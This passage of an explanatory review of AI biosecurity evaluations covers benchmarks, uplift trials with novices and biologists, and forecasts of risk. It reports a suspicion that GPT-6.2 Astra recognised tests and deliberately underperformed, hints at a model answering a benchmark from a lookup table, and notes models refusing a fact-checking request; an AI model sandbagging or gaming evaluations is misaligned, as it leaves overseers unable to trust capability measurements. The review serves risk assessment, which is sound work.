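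The full paper may have helped so little because the agents already remembered ProteinMPNN. Across the four agents, the paper raised average fidelity from 84.5% to 92.2%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 101.0% from the abstract alone. This doesn't show that an abstract is enough to rebuild a new tool, because an agent would have no earlier copies of it to remember. The agents also started with ProteinMPNN's training data. If a developer kept such data private, it could be the hardest part for an attacker to obtain.

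In a later SecureBio test, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored 77.9–106.6% on ReproBAIT. The lowest score would be a large advance on the October results if it came from a real generator of protein shapes. SecureBio's summary does not give the scores by tool, and GPT-5.6 Sol's lookup table is a good reason to check this first.

### Predicting results and inventing methods

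OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on several newer kinds of task. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) separates the tests OpenAI uses to assess "High" and "Critical" biological capability from additional assessments meant only to inform. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the card's descriptions of three exploratory tests.

Bio-Probe tests whether a model can predict the outcome of an experiment. Seven academics supplied 21 results from 2025 and 2026 that they had not yet shared publicly. The model reads a description of each experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. A model that could do this well would help researchers choose which experiments to run, and might help an attacker avoid many failed ones.

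Random guessing is too low a baseline for these predictions because scientists tend to test ideas they expect to work. If 14 of the 21 hypotheses were right, always predicting success would be 67% accurate and require no knowledge of biology. Predictions from other specialists in the same field would be an even better baseline.

The set is also small. A model that predicted 15 of 21 results correctly would have a success rate of 71%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 50% to 86%, so it might be little better than a coin toss. Results from the same academic may also resemble one another, which would make the true uncertainty larger. Bio-Probe could reveal a very large improvement between models but would be poor at detecting a small one.

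EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent a method for making biological predictions, such as how stable a protein will be or which bacteria a virus can infect. OpenAI measures how accurately the method predicts held-out results and grades its novelty separately. This is sensible because averaging the two would hide the difference between a standard method that works and an original one that doesn't. The grades also need different baselines. Accuracy is impressive if it exceeds that of the best existing method on the same data, while novelty depends on what researchers have already published and on who judges it.

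OpenAI chose this test because scientific creativity could lead a model to dangerous research that nobody had thought to test for. A high score on both measures would be evidence of creativity in computational biology. It would be weaker evidence that the model could devise a harmful plan, because a program can check a protein prediction within minutes, but it may take weeks to find out that a laboratory plan has failed.

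Two experts in pandemic science tested that kind of creativity more directly. They gave a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards short, open-ended prompts, as a novice might. They concluded that it "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". That is reassuring about novices looking for ideas, but it comes from only two people and is little evidence of what an expert could get from the model with sustained effort.

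### Simulated and real laboratories

The longest task in the card came from Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator. In a simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and check the results in two stages. The work would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, and nobody guided it once a run started.

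The simulation comes closer to end-to-end work than any exam, because an early mistake can affect every later step. But it let the model use the resources of an advanced, well-equipped facility, so even a perfect score would apply best to an attacker who had one. Like other proxy tasks, it may also leave out difficulties of the real work.

OpenAI has not yet set a score on this test that would indicate concerning uplift, so evaluators can use the test to compare models but not to judge how close a model is to providing such uplift.

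According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than its predecessor on OpenAI's High-level biology tests and slightly higher on the Critical-level ones, while Sequitur found large improvements. He suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed. This is possible, but the scores would also diverge if the model had become better at long, independent work without learning much more biology. Reading the records of failed attempts and repeating the tests in a form the model was less likely to recognise would help distinguish these explanations.

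OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that, in laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to all five intended targets. This is better evidence than a computer check because the proteins had to work physically. However, specialised models helped supply sequences and choose which candidates to test, so the result shows what the models could do together. The work had a harmless purpose, and people handled the physical testing.

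### What the tests cover

The tests also differ in how new their tasks are and which part of a threat pathway they resemble:

| Test | Degree of novelty | Part of a pathway | Comparison for its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | New questions about known problems | Solving laboratory problems on paper | Experts: 21.6% |
| DualChem | Private questions, mostly on known chemistry | Chemical knowledge and planning | Other models; top score about 67% |
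| ABC-Bench | Mostly documented procedures, some creative work | Computer work before an experiment | PhD biologists |
| ReproBAIT | Rebuilding published tools | Obtaining design software | The original tool, or its code under the same time limit |
| Bio-Probe | Unpublished results | Choosing experiments | Always predicting success, or other specialists |
| EUREKA-Bench | New methods | Developing ways to predict biological properties | Existing methods, for accuracy and novelty separately |
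| Sequitur | Known skills in a new combination | Planning and carrying out laboratory work, in simulation | Other models; no danger threshold yet |

Models have succeeded most clearly on familiar kinds of problem, where evaluators also have the best baselines. This makes it hard to tell whether models are worse at original work or evaluators just have less evidence about it. For example, the experts judged threat ideation in a single exercise, while SecureBio ran its knowledge tests at least ten times.

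High scores in several rows don't show that a model can complete the whole pathway. A model might solve problems on paper, build a design tool and plan an experiment, but fail to recognise that the tool's output was unsuitable for the experiment. Evaluators could test whether a model can connect these steps by making each task depend on the model's own earlier work.

None of these tests measures whether a novice could carry out a model's instructions by hand, so researchers have run trials with human participants.

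## How much do high-scoring models improve what people can do?

To measure uplift, researchers give some people an AI model and others only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do the same task.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers assign people to the groups at random because the keenest participants might otherwise all choose the chatbot, and they would probably have done better even without it. Random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly, although in a small trial one group can still get more of the talented people by luck. Researchers can instead have each person do some tasks with a model and others without, then compare that person's results.

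The control group can usually use the whole internet except for AI tools. Excluding AI takes some effort, because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results. The measured uplift also depends on the baseline. Anthropic measures uplift relative to the tools available in 2023, when models were much weaker, so it could find a large uplift from a new model that is no more useful than last year's.

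The task should be new to the participants, since people who already know a procedure gain little from advice about it. It also has to be hard enough that many people fail without a model, but not so hard that nearly everyone fails with one.

Graders shouldn't know which group a piece of work came from, because they might mark work from the group with the model more generously if they expect the model to help. Researchers can blind graders in this way, but participants know whether they have a chatbot, so part of any difference between the groups could come from confidence or motivation. Careful researchers also register their main measure of success before they see the results. If they instead tested 20 independent measures and the model affected none of them, they would still have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level.

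Researchers can express the same uplift in several ways. Suppose 5% of the control group succeeds and 17% of the group with a model does. The difference is 12 percentage points, and the second group is 3.4 times as likely to succeed (the risk ratio). Some researchers report an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success (5 to 95 and 17 to 83) and is about 3.9 here. The two ratios are close when success is rare but not when it is common. For example, a rise from 50% to 80% has a risk ratio of 1.6 but an odds ratio of 4.

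### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered six sets of written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program. The team randomly assigned them to use either models or only the internet, and each person typically did one long computer task, drawn from two further sets. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those with models could use several at once, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

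Accuracy was about 5% for novices without models and just over 17% for those with them, or about three and a half times as high. The team reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts scored about 22%. On a test about human pathogens, novices' average rose from 10.4% to 41.3% with models, while experts scored 31.0%. In molecular biology, experts scored 32.5%, still higher than the 25.3% for novices with models. The largest gain was on a computer task about DNA fragments, where the average score rose from 16.7% to 77.8%.

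Models made no clear difference on a long virology design task, where participants scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. The team had given both groups the published paper describing the underlying method. If much of a model's value lies in finding the right source, this would have removed most of its advantage. However, the result is hard to interpret because the team also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and models refused some requests.

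The average uplift is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less certain that other novices would benefit as much. Only ten people answered all the written questions, and some participants had experience in testing models or writing prompts. Most of the questions were also of a kind on which models already scored well.

Novices with models often did worse than the models did alone. In molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with help scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the figures were 60.5% and 42.2%. Part of the gap arises because novices had no way of knowing which model was best. But participants also seem to have rejected good advice. Most tried to check the models' answers, about half expressed uncertainty when models disagreed, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

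The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model helps most on open-ended questions. Another possible explanation is that some participants had found the exam's questions posted in full online, and the team stopped using the exam early for that reason.

Deferring to a model is a good strategy on a test where the model is usually right, but novices were poor judges of when it was right. When participants with models said they were 100% confident, their average score was only about 45%. Trusting a wrong answer might lose someone a few marks on a test, but it could waste weeks of work in a laboratory.

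Safeguards did not seem to hinder participants much. About 90% of those with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. Some may have met refusals without mentioning them, but refusals were clearly not the main obstacle.

### Biologists writing plans

Early trials with written plans found little uplift. In 2024, the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without language models. OpenAI ran a similar trial that year with 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students. Experts with access to a version of GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a 10-point scale than experts without it, and students with access scored 0.25 points higher than students without it, but neither difference was statistically significant.

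Later models have helped more. In a trial described in the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic gave PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons or defence 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Twelve people with Mythos Preview averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, while six with only the internet averaged 0.37.

The rubric also listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Protocols written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 of them on average. The best still had two, so nobody in the trial produced a protocol that would have worked as written. The biologists with the model got substantially closer, but a novice who followed any of their protocols would have failed, while an expert might have succeeded by finding and fixing the two errors in the best one.

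Anthropic had decided in advance to treat the result as notable if the average fell below 1.8 critical failures, or 10% of the 18 possible. If the failures were equally likely and independent, about 15% of protocols at that level would have none. At the observed average of 4.3, the same calculation gives less than 1%. Errors in real protocols probably cluster, so these percentages are rough, but they illustrate how a modest further drop in the average could produce the first protocols with no critical failures.

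Differences between models in this trial are harder to interpret. Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, more than the 5.6 in an earlier trial of the older Opus 4.5. The newer model isn't necessarily less helpful, because each group had only ten people, and those in the earlier trial could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 critical failures in five runs as an agent without a biologist, about the same as the people who used it. As in Zhang and colleagues' results, the human partner seems to have added little.

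In another trial, ten PhD-level biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Outside experts judged that no plan both showed high uplift from the model and was likely to succeed. They noticed the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. In separate tests, specialists using the model could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios, which suggests that the model supplements expertise more than it replaces it.

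Those specialists tended to find the model most helpful in the areas they knew least about. One of them cautioned that people may not notice errors outside their own field. This is a good reason to grade what people produce instead of asking them how much a model helped.

By June 2026, Anthropic thought that its newer model Mythos 5, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model fell short of its threshold for help with novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In September, MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the next version, urged the company to run larger evaluations with human participants. Groups of six to twelve can reveal a large effect but are too small to measure a modest one, which matters more when a model is close to a threshold.

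### Ten people in a laboratory

None of those biologists had to carry out a plan. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce proinsulin, a protein that the body turns into insulin. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1, and the other five could use only the internet.

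The work took three days, and the team recorded how many people completed each one. On the first day, all five people with the model succeeded, as did four of the five without it. On the second day, three of the five with the model succeeded, but only one of the remaining four in the control group did. Everyone who reached the third day completed it, so three of five people with the model and one of five without it finished on the first attempt.

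This difference is promising, but the evidence is very weak. If the model had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would still appear about a quarter of the time. Participants also got brief help from an expert when they were stuck, so the control group had more than the internet. The results of the second attempt are unclear. Romero-Severson and colleagues write that one more person in the control group succeeded, which would make two in total, but they give the total as three.

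The pilot was useful mainly for learning how to run such trials. An earlier version of the study used a ChatGPT model that could process images and audio, and its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. A grader who read only the instructions might have missed this error.

The team recommends dividing a procedure into segments so that people can attempt each one even if they failed the one before, just as a model can be started from a later milestone. They also argue that uplift studies should aim for detailed description instead of statistical significance, because people vary so much. Description is useful for finding out how a model helps or misleads people, but deciding whether it helps at all still requires a comparison large enough to rule out luck.

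### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit in Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone received safety training and four hours of training in using AI models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to have access to models and the internet, and 76 to have access to only the internet.

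The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence:

- measuring and transferring tiny volumes of liquid (micropipetting);
- growing human cells and keeping them alive (cell culture);
- assembling pieces of DNA into two plasmids (molecular cloning);
- producing a harmless virus in cells (virus production);
- measuring the amount of RNA in a sample (RNA quantification).

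The core sequence consisted of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The researchers gave participants a goal for each task but no method. Participants had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked.

The team blocked AI tools and messaging services for the control group, which could read online forums but not post questions. The other group could use all the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. To keep graders from knowing which group a sample came from, participants labelled their samples with codes, and two couriers who took no part in the grading collected them. Staff then mixed the two groups' samples before testing them.

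The main measure, registered in advance, was completion of all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), although some summaries wrongly state that nobody did. Completing all three wasn't the same as making a virus from start to finish, because participants did the tasks separately and received ready-made DNA for the virus production task.

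Active Site gives these success rates for each task:

| Task | With models (%) | Internet only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82 | 78 |
| Cell culture | 69 | 55 |
| Molecular cloning | 16 | 18 |
| Virus production | 18 | 12 |
| RNA quantification | 10 | 7 |
| All three core tasks | 5 | 7 |

The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. If models had no effect, a gap at least this large in their favour would occur about 6% of the time (P = 0.059), just above the usual 5% cut-off. The group with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts.

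Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, the cell culture results were 79.7% versus 62.5%, with a P value of 0.025. This apparently stronger result deserves less weight because attendance was not random. If struggling participants were more likely to drop out of one group than the other, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable. The team also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so one result near the significance cut-off is not very surprising.

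### What the main result can rule out

Only nine people finished, so one or two lucky people could have changed which group did better. People with models were 0.79 times as likely to finish as people without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with anything from models cutting the chance of finishing by about three quarters to models making it more than two and a half times as high.

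Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the sequence. Experts and forecasters surveyed separately also expected a clear benefit. Many fewer people succeeded, and at the observed success rate, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Under their original assumptions about statistical power, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take roughly 350 people per group.

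The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, such as models raising completion from 7% to 40%, but it is not evidence that models made no difference. It also does not provide a worst-case estimate, because the participants were novices with limited time. A determined attacker might work for longer, get help from other people or use models more skilfully.

### What partial progress added

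Graded outcomes gave the team more to compare, because many more people got partway through a task than finished it. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 steps. More people in the group with models completed 21 of the 22. The only exception was the final step of molecular cloning. (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17 steps, but the pattern is the same.)

Winning 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps weren't independent. If each were an independent coin toss, a given group would win at least 21 about once in 180,000 tries. But nobody could reach the fifth step of a task without passing the first four, so if a few more people in one group start a task, that group may lead at every later step without any further advantage. The 21 results are much closer to a handful of related comparisons than to 21 separate ones.

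Hong and colleagues accounted for this by analysing the furthest step each person reached. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further. The group with models also did better on most of the milestones they had registered before the trial, but slightly worse on the one for virus production.

Models seem to have helped many people get started. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner, and more of them began each task. This is progress, but its value depends on what stops people later.

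The team also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. Someone with a 10% chance of success without AI would have about a 14% chance with it. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the same model, there is about a one in seven chance that AI did not help or made success less likely.

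This estimate is only suggestive, partly because Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after the trial, when they knew that few people had finished. Researchers who choose a method then can favour one that produces a clearer answer, even unintentionally. The team tried several other statistical models and got broadly similar combined results, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

The estimate also relies on AI helping with all the tasks to a similar degree, because the statistical model adjusts each task's result towards the average of the others. The effect of this adjustment is clearest in the core sequence. In the raw results, people with models were 0.79 times as likely to finish as people without them, but the statistical model's estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The increase comes from evidence on other outcomes. Five tasks also provide little evidence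 for predicting the effect on a new one, particularly when AI seems to have helped with growing cells but not with assembling DNA.

### Wrong advice or missing hands-on skill?

Models that outscored experts on biology exams gave novices little measurable help in a laboratory. A common explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and can't easily put into words. For example, a novice may still fail to recognise unhealthy cells after a model has described how healthy ones look.

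Some of the participants' reports fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show the hand movements. Participants with access to models came to see them as less useful between the second and eighth weeks, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

But the models also gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Hong and colleagues found that models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials for molecular cloning, so although participants with models asked for materials sooner, they were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

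In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND tried to separate the two explanations. They reconstructed what participants did from their chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They focused on a part of the cloning task that needed no manual skill. Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a collection and a suitable method for joining them.

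In the original analysis, this step looked easy. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and 56 of those requested the correct fragments. Only 12 completed the task, so at least 44 people seemed to have known what to do but failed at the lab work.

However, many participants had requested several fragments, only some of which were correct. According to the notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the right fragments with the wrong method. Only 29 people had an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore as high as 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count.

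These figures support both explanations to some extent. Of the 65 people who had models and failed the task, 17 never requested materials, 31 ended with an approach that could not have worked, and 17 failed despite a workable one. More people failed because they chose the wrong approach than because their laboratory work was unsuccessful, but most people who chose a workable approach still failed.

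The 41% may overstate what other novices would achieve, because people who identified the right approach despite bad advice were probably more careful or more able than average, and those qualities would also help in the laboratory. As Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can know whether the 31 would have succeeded with better advice. If they had succeeded at the same rate as the 29, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the cloning task, or 32% instead of 16%. The 32% is an optimistic estimate, but it would be a substantial improvement on the control group's 18%.

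The pattern across tasks also suggests that missing hands-on skill is not the whole explanation. Cell culture requires sterile technique and visual judgement, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the novices completed it without a model or a teacher, and models seem to have helped most with this task. Models gave no advantage in completing molecular cloning, which began with a problem that a computer could solve. If missing hands-on skill were the main obstacle to uplift, models should have helped less with cell culture and more with molecular cloning.

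In the group with models, 14 people produced the virus, but only four of them also completed the other core tasks. In the control group, nine people produced it and five of them completed the others. The numbers are small, but they suggest that models helped more people produce the virus, and that this advantage didn't carry over to the main result because so few of those people also completed the cloning.

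Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and respond better to badly written prompts. This is a reason to expect more uplift from current models, particularly for novices who don't know what to ask. But it is evidence about the quality of the models' advice, not about what people achieve with it. A novice may ignore a correct answer, as Zhang and colleagues' participants seem to have done, or follow it and still contaminate the cells.

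### The missing trials

Researchers could test the two explanations by repeating the Active Site trial with current models. If wrong advice was the main obstacle, many more people with models should complete the cloning task. If the main obstacle was a lack of manual skill, more people should choose the right approach, but about the same share as before should succeed at the lab work. Adding a third group with correct written instructions and no model would help separate the explanations, because that group's failures could not come from bad advice.

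No such trial with 2026 models appears to have been published, so the best direct evidence about novices in a laboratory comes from models more than a year old. Evidence about newer models comes from tests, written plans and simulations. Anthropic says it is supporting longer studies of how laboratory skill and tacit knowledge affect the risk.

It also appears that no published laboratory trial has measured how much models help trained biologists. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. The report was not a randomised trial, so it can't establish what the researchers would have achieved without AI.

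Experts might gain less than novices because they already know much of what a model could tell them, or more because they can recognise wrong advice, ask better questions and carry out a good plan. A trial of experts would need harder tasks than the Active Site trial used, since someone who can already grow cells and assemble DNA would complete those tasks with or without a model.

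## Can performance on new tasks predict real-world uplift?

A developer can get a new model's test scores within days, while a trial with human participants takes months. Scores on new tasks would therefore be much more useful if they could predict uplift. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews hundreds of papers on biosecurity and AI, mostly to examine how benchmark scores relate to real-world risk and what work remains. Researchers still disagree about how the two are related.

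### From a score to a harm

Anyone who infers from a model's test score that the model is dangerous assumes four things: that the model would do as well on other tasks, that a person using it would benefit, that the benefit would carry over from a controlled setting to a real one, and that the person's added ability would lead to more harm.

The best evidence is on whether performance on test tasks predicts performance on other tasks, because evaluators can check this by giving the model new tasks. Scores on different tests tend to rise together, but results on earlier cyber ranges gave AISI little indication that models would solve Zero Energy.

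For hazardous tasks, evaluators can measure performance only on a safe proxy. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate their method for checking proxies with an exercise about making a harmless protein. Their formula gives this exercise an 88% chance of being a valid proxy for a more dangerous task, but they assumed the formula's parameters for the example. With those parameters, even a proxy with no similarity to the dangerous task would have a 68% chance of being valid, so the formula is no use until someone fits it to real data.

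In several studies, a model's performance has not predicted how well people perform when using it. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study often scored far below the models they were using. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026) asked non-experts to plan simulated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group used only public tools, another had a model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

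The experts sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as highly as those in an expert's plan. But of the four fields, the team confirmed a material improvement over public tools only in the radiological one. A model can apparently give expert-quality instructions without measurably improving what its users produce. The group with only public tools did not return on the second day, so people who revised their plans with the model may have improved partly because they had more time.

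The inference seems to work better for skilled people doing harmless work on a computer. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines a benchmark that AI agents had largely mastered, in which they reproduce the results of scientific papers. Its randomised study of five people and 20 papers found that people finished sooner and recovered better from obstacles when working with an agent. A high score and a real benefit went together in this case, but the evidence is weak because all five people were co-authors of the study and knew when they had an agent.

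Moving from a controlled setting to a real one can also change the result. CSIS contrasts two studies of how models affect people's work in biology. AISI found that models helped non-experts write feasible virology protocols, while in the Active Site trial, models had no significant effect on completing the laboratory work. The studies used different tasks and people, so the contrast doesn't measure how much of the benefit is lost between writing a protocol and carrying it out.

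Even the Active Site laboratory trial was easier than real life in some ways. As Hong and colleagues acknowledge, participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. The models also had no safety filters, while ordinary users may meet refusals. When Turner asked AI agents to check the facts in his review, nearly every model he tried refused at some point because of the subject. The trial was harder than real life in other ways, since participants couldn't ask anyone for help or study at home.

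The inference from added ability to added harm has the least evidence. Harm also depends on how many people want to cause it, whether anyone stops them and how well defences work. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks actual incidents above every test and trial as evidence, but points out that even an incident might not be conclusive. Investigators would have to show that the attacker would have failed without AI.

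Uncertainty also accumulates at each stage from test score to other tasks, to users, to real settings and to harm. Suppose the correlation between each stage and the next is 0.7. If each stage depends only on the one before, the correlation between test score and harm is 0.7^4, or about 0.24. The score would then account for about 6% of the variation in harm.

### What forecasters expected from the Active Site trial

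Before the Active Site results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict what share of novices would complete all three core tasks. The respondents were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

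| | Internet only (%) | With models (%) | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8 | 16 | 2.0 |
| Virology experts (median) | 30 | 40 | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12 | 27 | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6 | 5.2 | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

If 27% of the 77 people with models had finished, about 21 would have done so, but only four did. With a true success rate of 27%, a result that low would occur about once in a million trials, and at the superforecasters' 16%, about 0.4% of the time. The 12% forecast for the control group is more plausible, since five or fewer successes would occur about 9% of the time at that rate.

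About 12 points of the forecasters' 22-point error came from overestimating how many novices would succeed without AI, and about 10 came from overestimating how much the models would help. If the forecasters had known that 6.6% of the control group would succeed and had still expected models to multiply success by 2.25, they would have predicted that about 15% would succeed with models.

The trial can't rule out that models help as much as the forecasters expected, because its confidence interval for the ratio extends to 2.62. The evidence that the forecasters were wrong about how many people would finish is stronger than the evidence that they were wrong about the relative benefit.

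The superforecasters' forecasts were closest to the actual success rates, and the virologists' were furthest away. But the virologists' median forecasts implied the smallest relative benefit from models, which was closer to what happened. Parry and colleagues caution against firm conclusions about the groups because there were only 17 virologists.

Many experts had reason to expect a benefit. In an essay for METR, Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, recalls that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The forecasts are a reason not to assume that a model with such a score will help a novice in the laboratory. But they are not a clean test of that assumption, because nobody asked the forecasters to predict from benchmark scores alone. Hong and colleagues also cite evidence that forecasters tend to overestimate the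 effects of treatments in social science.

Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that, in 2028, people would cause a disease outbreak, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

After the results came out, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

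The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without. In that scenario, their median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. In their judgement, a fivefold increase in laboratory success would only about double the risk. This is a rare attempt to quantify how much greater ability increases harm, but the estimates are opinions that nobody can check against data.

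The median forecast for a real repeat in 2026 was that 7% of people with models would succeed, rising to 11% in 2030. Half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. That range is surprisingly narrow for a group whose median had just been five times too high, though the forecasters had seen one another's answers by then.

### Predicting uplift from cheap tests

Vaccaro and colleagues propose replacing such judgements with a surrogate model, a formula that estimates uplift from benchmark scores. Researchers would take past trials, look up the benchmark scores of the models in them and fit an equation:

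U = β1 × BM1 + β2 × BM2 + … + βn × BMn

U is the uplift ratio, which is people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it. Each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is the change in predicted uplift when that score rises by one point. A developer could put a new model's scores into the equation and immediately get an estimate. Researchers would save human trials for occasional checks and for models whose predicted uplift passed a set limit. They would use different benchmarks for each field, such as graduate-level biology exams for biological uplift and tests of writing exploits for hacking.

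Nobody has fitted this equation yet, and the table of public studies that Vaccaro and colleagues compiled shows how little data there is. Only five of its nine entries give an uplift ratio, all for biology. Some of these five cover several models, so there are nine ratios in total, from about six models. An equation with six benchmarks could match the average results for six models perfectly even if none of the benchmarks were related to uplift.

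The ratios also vary between studies of the same model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release document reported a ratio of 2.1 for drafting plans to acquire biological weapons. A later study reported 1.5 on a task with the same description, and a third reported 1.32 on a virology task. The model's benchmark scores did not change between studies, so an equation that uses only those scores would give the same prediction each time. A better prediction would require information about the task, the participants and the internet-only group.

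Small trials can also make the uplift ratio infinite. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a control group of ten has about a 50% chance of containing no successes, which makes the ratio's denominator zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that AI has made a task newly possible. That makes sense if people can't do the task unaided, but not if the control group was just too small to include anyone who could.

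The most serious problem is extrapolation, because the equation would have to make its most important predictions in a range where it has no data. The largest ratio in the table is 2.5, while the paper suggests 5 as an example of the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern. Suppose old models with benchmark scores of 20%, 30% and 40% had uplift ratios of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8. A straight line through these results gives a ratio of 3.3 at a score of 90%. But the true ratio might stay near 2 because users lack manual skill, or reach 10 because advice becomes far more useful once people can rely on it.

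SecureBio cites coding agents as an example of such a jump because their usefulness rose abruptly when they became good enough for many real programming jobs. The opposite error can occur when a benchmark saturates. A score of 95% can rise by only five points, so the equation would predict little extra uplift however much the next model improved.

Occasional trials could expose these errors, but researchers would need to choose some of the models to test at random. If they tested only models with high predicted uplift, they would miss any model whose uplift the equation had wrongly predicted to be low.

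SecureBio proposes looking for "correlates of uplift", analogous to the immune measurements that vaccine researchers use to predict protection. Researchers would read participants' conversations with a model, identify the mistakes that held people back and check whether a benchmark detects the same mistakes. If it doesn't, they could write new questions that do. Each trial would then supply many observations about where help failed, instead of a single ratio. Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis of the Active Site trial did part of this work. Researchers would still need more trials to find out whether people succeed when the advice improves.

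### How far an actor still has to go

A single uplift figure also hides differences between users. CSIS describes a partly built ladder leading to a "gate", the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. A higher gate is harder to reach, but the harm behind it isn't necessarily worse. The value of a new rung depends on which other rungs are still missing.

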